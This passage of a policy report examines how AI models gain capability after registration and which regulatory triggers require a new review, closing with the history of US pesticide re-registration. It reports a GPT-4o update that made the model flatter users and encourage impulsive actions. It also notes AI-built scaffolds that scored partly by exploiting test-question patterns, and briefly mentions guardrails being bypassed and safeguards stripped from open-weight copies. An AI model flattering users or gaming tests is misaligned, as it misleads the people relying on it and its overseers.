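- someone changes the model's weights through further training;
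- the weights stay the same, but the model gets better scaffolding, more tools or more computing time for each answer;
- testers discover an ability the model already had;
- the world around the model changes, so the same ability can do more harm or less.

### Further training

Developers often retrain a model and release it under almost the same name. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles, lists two versions of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. The September version scored 72.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 test, and the one dated 17 October scored 78.1 percent. A registry entry for "V4.1 Flash" would have been out of date after five weeks.

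Further training also takes little compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Alder could fine-tune Heron more than a dozen times, using 1 percent each time, without reaching the 20 percent rise in compute that requires a full new filing under the McKernon proposal.

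Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it. An early example is Orca, which researchers made by training a small LLaMA model on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The extra training took about 2.5 percent of the original compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Orca then roughly matched a version of ChatGPT trained with ten times as much compute. The method needs a stronger model as a teacher, so it helps weaker models catch up but can't improve the strongest one.

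AI agents can now do some of this work. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) measured how much other models' test scores improved when the agents training them used more tokens. Each extra point took an average of 3.7 million more tokens on school mathematics and 0.9 million on simple programming. On a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million more tokens produced one extra correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents mostly refined their initial strategy and did not find a better one. An amateur with an agent could therefore improve an open model's simpler skills, but improving the hardest ones probably still takes an expert.

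### Expressing the gains as training compute

A five-point gain on one test may mean much more than a five-point gain on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, a researcher measures the score of a model trained with C operations, adds the enhancement and measures the score again. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score:

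compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat a version of GPT-3 trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the enhancement was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. An enhancement with the same effect would make a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations perform on those tasks like one trained with 10^26, but would raise its recorded training compute by only about 0.1 percent.

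Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and some were above 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on three kinds of question | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
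| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Scaffolding that plans and corrects mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favoured their new techniques. The gain can also look enormous when extra training compute barely helps with a task. By one estimate, the same round of fine-tuning was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 on school mathematics and by 1,700 on harder problems, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausible. Gains from different techniques probably don't multiply, because two techniques may fix the same mistakes. The review is good evidence that cheap changes can greatly improve a model's capability, but a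 regulator can't use it to predict how much a particular model will improve.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Anthropic informally estimated the gain from post-training enhancements at threefold a year, on top of the efficiency gains in training new models. If Heron, trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, could benefit from all of these techniques, after two years it would perform like a model trained with about 9.5 × 10^26 operations. That is probably too high, since some new techniques work only with new models. Most of the data also come from a short period, since nearly all the enhancements in the 2023 review dated from 2022 and 2023.

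### The same model in a different setup

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100 percent in an adapted one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent in the same two setups. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher if it needs fewer moves.

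The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it retains only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, but the adapted setup is closer to what customers get because OpenAI uses the same features in its own products.

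The setup can also change which model looks strongest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2 percent, Faisal reports, but Astra comes first in ARC Prize's overall results table. A registry limited to the top few models could therefore list different ones depending on which scores officials used.

A third party can produce gains this large without the developer's involvement. Strands Agents, which makes open-source scaffolding, reported a score of 99.95 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16 percent in ARC Prize's table. Strands Agents was promoting its own product, but anyone can download the software and try it. If only the developer had to report changes, nobody would have had to tell the registry about this gain.

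AI models can also write scaffolding. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds to help a fixed model answer questions about what other people believe. On one platform, the model's score rose by 0.31 when a stronger model wrote the scaffold and by 0.17 when it wrote its own. Several scaffolds together covered 97 percent of the model's original errors, more than any single scaffold. The best scaffolds worked partly by exploiting regular patterns in the test questions, so some of the gain would disappear on other tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 gains may also be smaller elsewhere, because remembering earlier moves is unusually valuable in a puzzle game. The same setup might add much less to a model's knowledge of biology.

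### More computing time for each answer

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each setting of an earlier version of Astra, along with the cost of the whole test:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
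| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard setup, raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score. It also cut the cost by about a third, probably because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. In the adapted setup, effort made little difference. A registry that recorded only testers' spending would be misleading, since the most expensive run in the table had one of the lowest scores.

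The consequences for compute thresholds could be serious. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in computing per answer (inference) is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten in inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations is far below the thresholds in New York and the EU. If a user gives it 10,000 times the usual computing for each answer, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. The 0.7 is uncertain, and the studies behind the formula give a range of 0.5 to 1. At 0.5, the model would only just reach 10^26, and at 1 it would reach 10^28.

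Ord accepts that this may not work for every model. Many methods of using more computing eventually stop producing gains. The gains are largest on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and on tasks that take people a long time. Hacking fits both descriptions fairly well. Cost is another limit. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the computing costs $100. That is too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but an attacker with one valuable target could easily afford it.

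Counting the computing used for each answer towards the threshold would change what the law regulates. A model's training compute is the same for every user, but the computing used per answer varies, so the same model could be above the threshold in a bank and below it in a school. Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 operations and also smaller ones, perhaps from 10^24, whose developers have trained them to make good use of long reasoning. This is sensible, though officials would have to decide what counts as such training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement that training compute works as a first filter but not as a whole system of regulation. It also criticises proposals for regulating computing at the time of use for rarely addressing the technical methods for monitoring it.

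Gains from extra computing can also become permanent. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a search that called its model thousands of times to choose better moves than the model would have alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the search's choices, and repeated the process with the improved model. Alder could do something similar by giving Heron a large computing budget to work on thousands of problems, then training it on the correct solutions. The updated Heron would do quickly what had previously required that budget.

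### Abilities that testers find later

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 test in July 2026. About three weeks after the model's broad launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that two settings, which kept the model's reasoning and summarised long records, raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

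OpenAI had not changed the model, and ChatGPT already used both settings. Customers therefore had the stronger system all along, and the official score measured a setup that few of them used. OpenAI's explanation is convincing, because the standard setup made the model work out each game from scratch after every move, though the company did have an interest in raising a poor score.

The same kind of mistake about a dangerous ability would mean a registry had understated the risk from the start. The company that got past Fable 5's guardrails in June also revealed something the model could already do. Asking a model to reason step by step is an older example. It needs no new training, and people discovered how well it worked only after they had built models large enough to benefit.

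### When the surroundings change

Claude Opus 5 had the highest ARC-AGI-3 score in ARC Prize's table when it came out on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high 40 days later, even in the standard setup, so Opus 5 was no longer exceptional although it hadn't changed.

If the test had measured hacking, Opus 5 could also have become less dangerous as defenders used the newer model to fix software flaws. For example, if Heron can exploit 40 common flaws and software companies fix 30 of them, Heron can exploit only 10, and its registry entry overstates the danger.

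The danger can also grow. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected a language model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. If many laboratories began to accept orders from software, a model that could plan a dangerous synthesis would be more dangerous than it is now, even if it planned no better. Falling prices have a similar effect. An attack that needs 1,000 attempts at $10 each costs $10,000, and a tenfold fall in the price of running the model cuts that to $1,000. No test of Heron alone would detect any of this, so officials would also have to follow developments in security, laboratories and prices.

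### Changes that users don't know about

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. Users had little way of knowing when or how OpenAI had updated either model.

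Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused behaviour with ability. The study's first version tested only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "composite" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. The later version included composite numbers, and it attributes part of the fall in accuracy to GPT-4 becoming less likely to reason step by step when asked. The objection was sound, but a hospital that relied on the March version of GPT-4 would still have had a problem in June. A registry should therefore record changes in behaviour and changes in ability separately.

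According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had by then received five major updates.

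OpenAI had not intended this change, so even an honest developer filing a report on 25 April would have left it out. Under the McKernon proposal, developers confirm their entries twice a year, which could also have missed a version that lasted only days. Officials could catch more of these changes by regularly asking a model the same questions. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, using questions from 21 benchmarks and testing both monthly and daily. Officials would have to keep some questions secret and test the version the public was using.

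### What an entry would have to record

A score on its own can't show drift, because a later tester won't know what to hold constant. Heron's entry would need at least four kinds of detail:

| Detail | What to record | What it would help officials notice |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The release date and a digital fingerprint of the weights | Further training under the same name |
| Tools | The scaffolding and its version, the tools available and what the model can remember | A stronger setup around the same weights |
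| Computing budget | The effort setting, tokens, number of attempts and cost | Gains from longer reasoning or more attempts |
| Test conditions | The date, tasks, instructions and testers, and whether safeguards were on | Abilities that earlier tests missed |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file of weights. If Alder changes even one weight, the code will almost certainly be different. A different code shows that the weights have changed but not whether the change matters, so officials would still need to test the model.

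The two versions of Astra show why the other details are necessary. In the standard setup, the September version scored 62.7 percent and the November version 70.3, a rise of 7.6 points. Someone who compared September's standard score with November's adapted one would see a rise of 37.3 points and might credit all of it to the new version. Officials should run a new version in both the old setup and the new one. They also need tests on which scores can still rise. The September version had already scored 99.9 percent in the adapted setup, so ARC-AGI-3 could hardly show any further gain.

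Companies' safety policies are often vague about how later enhancements could change a model's capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25 percent on how well it accounted for such enhancements. The developer had said it prepared models for testing with the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use, but the review called for more detail, especially on models that improve when given more computing power per answer.

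Davidson and colleagues also suggest a safety buffer, so that protections apply before a model reaches the level officials consider dangerous. If that level is 60 percent on a hacking test, and officials think better scaffolding could add 25 points, as the two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzles, they would require protections at 35 percent. Officials would partly have to guess the size of the buffer, and a large one would impose protections on some models that never became dangerous.

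### Once the weights are public

A registry can record the version of an open-weight model that its developer released, but it can't track changes to copies. Anyone can fine-tune a copy in private, remove its safeguards, connect it to new tools and give it as much computing as they can afford. Officials won't know how many altered versions exist or what they can do. Faisal notes that all the winning entries in ARC Prize's 2026 competition can run offline, where no company's server records how people use them.

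A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw a version. OpenAI could start replacing the faulty GPT-4o within three days because the model ran on computers it controlled. If Alder had published Heron's weights, it could release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep using it.

Computing costs still impose some limit. Ord points out that if a model needs a great deal of computing for each answer, whoever downloads it has to pay for that computing. Publishing its weights therefore spreads its abilities less widely than publishing those of an equally capable model that is cheap to run. Large users might also have to rent chips from cloud companies, which could keep records. But these limits would do little to stop someone who needs only a few expensive answers. Officials can keep testing the published version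 with the best public scaffolding and warn people about what they find, but they can stop a dangerous version from spreading only before the developer publishes it.

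## When does a changed model need a new review?

Developers change their models too often for officials to review every change, so a registry needs a rule for which changes require a new review. That rule depends on when an updated model still counts as the one that was registered. If changing a single weight created a new model, officials would receive a stream of filings about trivial updates. But a developer could replace the entire model without filing anything if the registry identified models only by name.

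### Why a molecule is easier to register

Drug regulators rarely have this problem. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a molecule, and the molecule in a patient's tablet is the one that the company tested. The law helped to create this clear unit of approval through categories such as the "new molecular entity". Many people handle an AI model, and any of them can fine-tune it or put it inside new scaffolding, which may change how dangerous it is. A developer can also train another model with almost the same design and data as an old one, and it isn't obvious that the second model should count as new.

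The same uncertainty makes evidence harder to use. Regulators can combine reports from a thousand patients who took a drug because they all took the same thing. But when a thousand firms use Heron, each with its own fine-tuning and tools, officials may learn little about the others from an accident at one. Before they can reopen an entry because of an incident, they have to decide which versions the incident is evidence about.

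Carpenter and Ezell think that policy or the structure of the industry could eventually supply the conditions that are now missing for FDA-style approval of AI.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI treat a changed model differently depending on who changes it. A model begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. It remains the same model whatever its developer does to it after that, before or after release. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would therefore probably count as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, confirms that no amount of further training by the original developer produces a new model. If Alder doubled Heron's training compute next year, Heron would still have a single entry on the EU's list. Alder would have to keep its documentation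 current and, if Heron posed systemic risk, assess that risk continuously.

When a different company changes the model, that company may become a "provider", the EU's term for whoever is legally responsible for a model. This happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses compute:

compute used for the modification > one third of the original training compute

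For Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that crosses it must document its changes and summarise the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed number would cover people who work with large models but miss people who make the same kind of change to small models. A relative threshold is fair to modifiers, but it has little to do with danger, since fine-tuning that greatly improves a model often takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. A company could also remove a model's refusals with very little training.

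The European Commission accepts that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy burden. That is a good reason to exempt a hospital that teaches a model its own abbreviations. The rule would be better with a separate test for small changes that make a model much more dangerous.

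The guidelines also don't explain how to add up changes by different companies. Suppose four firms modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original training compute. Together they double the total training compute, but each firm could argue that its share was below a third.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

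### Events that reopen a report

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice accept triggers that don't depend on compute. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires them to write a report before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, and to share the report with the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

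The developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples:

- one of the conditions in the report has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing for each answer;
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way;
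- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments, such as better tests, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

Suppose Alder's report argues that Heron can't carry out a serious cyberattack because it needs a person's help every few minutes. The scaffolding that lets Heron work alone for a day makes that argument wrong, even though Heron's weights haven't changed. Because Alder is making the change deliberately, it must finish a full new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the scaffolding. If an outsider finds a way past Heron's refusals, Alder has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it to do the same.

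A developer must normally give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version first. The Code also sets a six-month deadline for updating the reports on a developer's most capable models.

This is the best set of triggers now in use, because it covers capability gains that need no further training as well as new findings about abilities a model already had. Its weakness is that developers judge whether their own explanations still hold. A developer that describes the conditions vaguely will rarely have to admit that one has been met. The AI Office can check, because the Commission has the power to demand information and evaluate a model itself, but it has to suspect a problem first.

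### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Both states require a new transparency report when a developer deploys "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes this wording from California's SB 53. Neither law defines the phrase. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists New York's definitions, which include basic terms such as "property" and "model weight" but not this one.

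Each large frontier developer sets its own test in its safety framework. One company could choose a rise of five points on a hacking test and another a doubling of training compute, so the same update could require a report from one and not the other. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but doesn't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn which test it uses. No official has to approve the report in either case, so it isn't a review.

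The laws also count a developer's later training, including reinforcement learning, towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, which is how fine-tuning brought Heron within New York's Act. Once a model is above the threshold, the count has no further effect. If Alder doubled the training of a model that began at 3 × 10^26 operations, a new report could be required only if the model counted as "substantially modified", a phrase that is undefined.

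### The triggers developers chose for themselves

Leading developers had their own rules for repeating safety tests before any of these laws took effect. The early rules were based on increases in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for new tests after a fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for them at every sixfold increase.

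Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024, and in February 2026 it reorganised its policy around regular risk reports. Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure in February 2025 and committed to testing its most powerful models "regularly".

OpenAI replaced its doubling rule in April 2025 with a list of situations that require a review. The list includes new frontier models, and agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. It also includes significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer apply as a result. Smaller updates and distilled models need a review if their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount.

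The newer triggers fit the technology better, because a trigger based on doubled compute misses gains from scaffolding and distillation, but they are harder to enforce. An auditor can use training records to check whether compute doubled, but honest experts can disagree about whether a gain was significant. A developer also can't know that an update is unexpectedly capable until it has tested it, so it has to test the update to find out whether a review is required. It can deal with this by running a short set of tests on every update and a full assessment when the short tests show a large rise in capability. An outside auditor could then check both sets of results.

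### Approving changes in advance

American medical-device law lets a manufacturer have planned changes reviewed in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device and the tests that each change must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If a later change follows the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

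Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI-enabled software two years later. In each plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

For example, a company might sell software that finds lung tumours in scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version, provided that this version still finds at least 92 percent of tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. A version that looks for liver disease would need a new submission, because the FDA reviewed the software for a different use.

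Manufacturers have only begun to use these plans. By January 2025, a month after issuing its final guidance, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them without a plan.

From late 2027 or 2028, a similar EU rule will apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the safety requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

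*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear what should happen if the retailer only lowers the score that an applicant needs for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provided. The code and training data stay the same, but the system may now treat some groups of applicants differently.

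### What can go wrong with a plan

Providers have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible, since the more changes the first assessment covers, the fewer new assessments they will need. A plan that allows "improvements to accuracy" would cover almost any change. The regulator has to insist that the plan name specific changes and set numerical limits, and that takes expertise.

A change can also pass every test in its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation will be and another to watch patients afterwards. The second system uses the first system's risk scores to set its alarms. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, as its plan allows, and its accuracy improves. But a given score now means something different, so the alarms may go off too late for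 some patients, even though the second system hasn't changed.

The approach also depends on manufacturers running the tests they promised, and experience with drugs gives some reason to doubt that they will. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. A change control plan gives a company a stronger incentive to run the tests, because it can't lawfully release the change until they are done, but someone still has to check that they were.

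The largest difficulty for a registry is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Schnurr points out that such systems generally lack the initial assessment that the EU's rule uses as a baseline for later changes. A plan for Heron would have to rely on limits to dangerous abilities instead. Suppose Heron completes 30 percent of a hacking test at registration, and its plan allows updates until it reaches 40 percent. Three updates that each add four points bring it to 34, 38 and 42 percent. The third needs a new review, even though it is no larger than the others, because the limit applies to the total rise since registration. The McKernon proposal has no such running total.

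Such a plan would still miss an ability that nobody thought to test. OpenAI didn't expect its April 2025 update to make GPT-4o flatter its users, so a plan written beforehand would probably have had no limit on flattery.

### Three changes to one model

Suppose Alder trains a second model, Osprey, with 3 × 10^26 operations. Alder sells it in the EU, California and New York, has signed the EU's Code and is a large frontier developer. Then three things happen:

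- (a) Birch, the small firm that distilled Heron, fine-tunes Osprey with 2 × 10^25 operations;
- (b) Osprey gets better scaffolding, either from Alder or from an outside firm;
- (c) Birch distils Osprey into a smaller model, Wren, using 5 × 10^24 operations.

| Change | EU one-third rule | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Change control plan, if Alder had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
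| (a) Birch fine-tunes Osprey | Not triggered, unless Birch can't estimate Osprey's compute | No update by Birch; Alder updates its report if it learns of a change that undermines it | No report from Birch | Doesn't bind Birch |
| (b) Alder releases scaffolding | Not triggered | Update before release, if the gain undermines Alder's report | Report only if Alder's framework counts this as a substantial modification | New review, unless the plan foresaw the change and it passes the tests |
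| (b) An outside firm releases scaffolding | Not triggered | Alder updates its report after finding out, if the gain undermines it | No report from the outside firm | Doesn't bind the outside firm |
| (c) Birch distils Osprey into Wren | Unclear whether distillation counts as a modification | No update by Birch | No report; Wren is below 10^26 | Doesn't bind Birch |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, Birch's duties after the fine-tuning in (a) depend, oddly, on what Alder has disclosed. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of Osprey's training compute, or 10^26 operations. Birch used only a fifth of that, so it doesn't become a provider. But if Birch can't find out or estimate how much compute Alder used, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Birch used six times that amount, so it would take on the full duties for a model with systemic risk.

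To fall outside the rule, Birch wouldn't need an exact figure, only evidence that Osprey took at least 6 × 10^25 operations to train, three times what Birch used. The rule also gives Alder a reason to publish the number, which would spare all its customers this work. If Birch fine-tunes Osprey through Alder's servers and never controls the weights, the Commission may also treat Alder as the one making the change.

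In California and New York, Birch has no duties, because only the compute that Birch itself has used can make it a frontier developer.

Scaffolding uses no training compute, so (b) can't trigger the one-third rule, whoever builds it. The Code is the only rule in force that lists new tools as a reason to update a report. It works well when Alder releases the scaffolding. When an outside firm releases it, Alder has to notice the product, test it with Osprey and conclude that the earlier report no longer holds. None of these rules requires the outside firm to do anything.

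In (c), Wren's training compute is above 10^23 operations, the level at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. If Birch sells Wren in the EU, it must therefore document how it made the model and summarise the training data. But Wren is below 10^25, and the Commission doesn't count the compute that went into a distilled model's parent, so the law doesn't presume that Wren poses systemic risk. Birch need not assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates Wren individually.

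The data that Birch used could change this answer. If Osprey wrote private training material for Wren, the computing used to write it does count, including for material that Birch threw away. Suppose Osprey has 10^12 active parameters and wrote 3 trillion tokens, of which Birch kept 1 trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing them all took about 2 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^24, operations. Adding Wren's own training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. If Birch had generated only the trillion tokens it kept, the finished model would have been the same, but the total would have been 7 × 10^24, below the threshold. If Alder keeps Osprey's size secret, Birch may not be able to calculate the total.

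The guidelines also leave it unclear whether distilling a model counts as modifying it. Schnurr lists distillation among the changes to a model that could matter for high-risk systems. If it also counted under the guidelines, Birch would be far below the one-third threshold, because its 5 × 10^24 operations are less than 2 percent of Osprey's training compute. But if Birch knew nothing about Osprey's compute, the substitute line of 3.3 × 10^24 would apply, and Birch would again have heavy duties.

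When Osprey's training compute is public and the amount of generated data is modest, whoever made the change doesn't have to do a safety review for Birch's fine-tuning, the outside firm's scaffolding or Wren. A registry could close much of this gap by requiring anyone who sells a modified version of a registered model, sells scaffolding built for one or distils one to run a short published set of tests before release. A large rise in scores since the last full review would require a new one. The rule would need an exemption for hobbyists and small internal projects.

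## What happened when the United States re-reviewed its old pesticides?

Most rules for changed AI models require a new review when someone alters the product. American pesticide law also requires one when enough time has passed. A pesticide can stay the same for decades while scientists learn more about it and Congress tightens the standard it has to meet, so an old approval may no longer be justified. In 1972 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reassess the pesticides already on the market within four years. The agency finished those decisions in 2008 and has since fallen far behind on the next round.

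### How a pesticide gets onto the register

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it. The company submits safety studies and a proposed label, and the EPA decides whether the product, used as the label directs, would cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment. Registration is therefore a licence. The EPA weighs a product's benefits against its harms, so it can register one that does some harm if farmers gain enough from using it.

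Earlier laws required much less. *Pesticide Problems, Part I* (Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres, 2026) reports that Congress passed the first federal pesticide law in 1910 because farmers were buying products that were too weak to kill insects or strong enough to damage crops. That law covered purity but not human health. The original FIFRA, in 1947, made companies register pesticides with the Department of Agriculture and print warnings on dangerous ones. Until 1964, a company could still register a product over officials' objections. The EPA took over the register in 1970, and the modern safety test dates from 1972.

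So the EPA inherited tens of thousands of products that had never been assessed under that test. For many of them, there was little evidence on whether they caused cancer or birth defects or harmed wildlife. Congress wanted all of them reassessed by 1976. When the EPA fell behind, Congress extended the deadline by a year, then dropped it in 1978.

### New approvals with missing data

By then the backlog had also made the market unfair. A company that wanted to sell a copy of an old pesticide could have to supply modern studies, while the original stayed on sale without them. In 1978 Congress created conditional registration, which lets the EPA approve a product before all the required data exist. It applies in three situations:

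- the product is identical or very similar to one already on the register;
- the company wants to add a new use for a registered pesticide;
- the active ingredient is new, and the company has not had enough time to produce some of the required data.

For a new ingredient, the EPA must also find that using the product in the meantime is in the public interest and won't cause unreasonable adverse effects.

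This was fairer to newcomers, but it added more incomplete files to the ones the agency was already failing to reassess. It also depended on the agency to follow up. In 2003 the EPA conditionally registered the insecticide clothianidin and asked for a field study of its effects on honeybees. The agency accepted the study the maker eventually supplied, but in 2010 EPA scientists re-examined it, found flaws and said another was needed. Clothianidin stayed on sale throughout. In 2013 Congress's audit office found that the EPA had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had met their conditions.

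### The 1988 law

Congress tried again in 1988 with a programme called reregistration. It covered every pesticide containing an active ingredient found in a product first registered before 1 November 1984. The active ingredient is the chemical that kills or controls the pest, and hundreds of products can share one. The EPA grouped about 1,150 ingredients into 613 cases so that it could review closely related chemicals together.

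The law, reproduced by FindLaw and summarised by PolicyRisk, divided the work into five phases:

| Phase | What had to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The EPA lists the ingredients in order of priority | Up to 10 months from the law's effective date |
| 2 | Makers say whether they want reregistration, identify missing or inadequate studies and commit to replacing them | 3 months after listing |
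| 3 | Makers summarise their old studies and certify that the raw data are available | 12 months after listing |
| 4 | The EPA checks these submissions and asks for anything still missing | 18, 24 or 33 months, depending on priority |
| 5 | The EPA reviews the new studies and decides | Makers have up to 4 years to supply data, plus 2 in extraordinary circumstances |

Ingredients that the EPA had already partly reviewed went on a separate list and skipped phases two and three. For the rest, priority went to ingredients that could leave residues in food, drinking water or fish, those with large gaps in their data, and those that farm workers were most likely to be exposed to.

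The law treated any study submitted before 1970 as inadequate unless the pesticide's maker could show otherwise. The demand for raw data was also a sensible precaution, because a summary of a fabricated study can look sound. In the 1970s, federal inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory that had tested many pesticides, was fabricating results.

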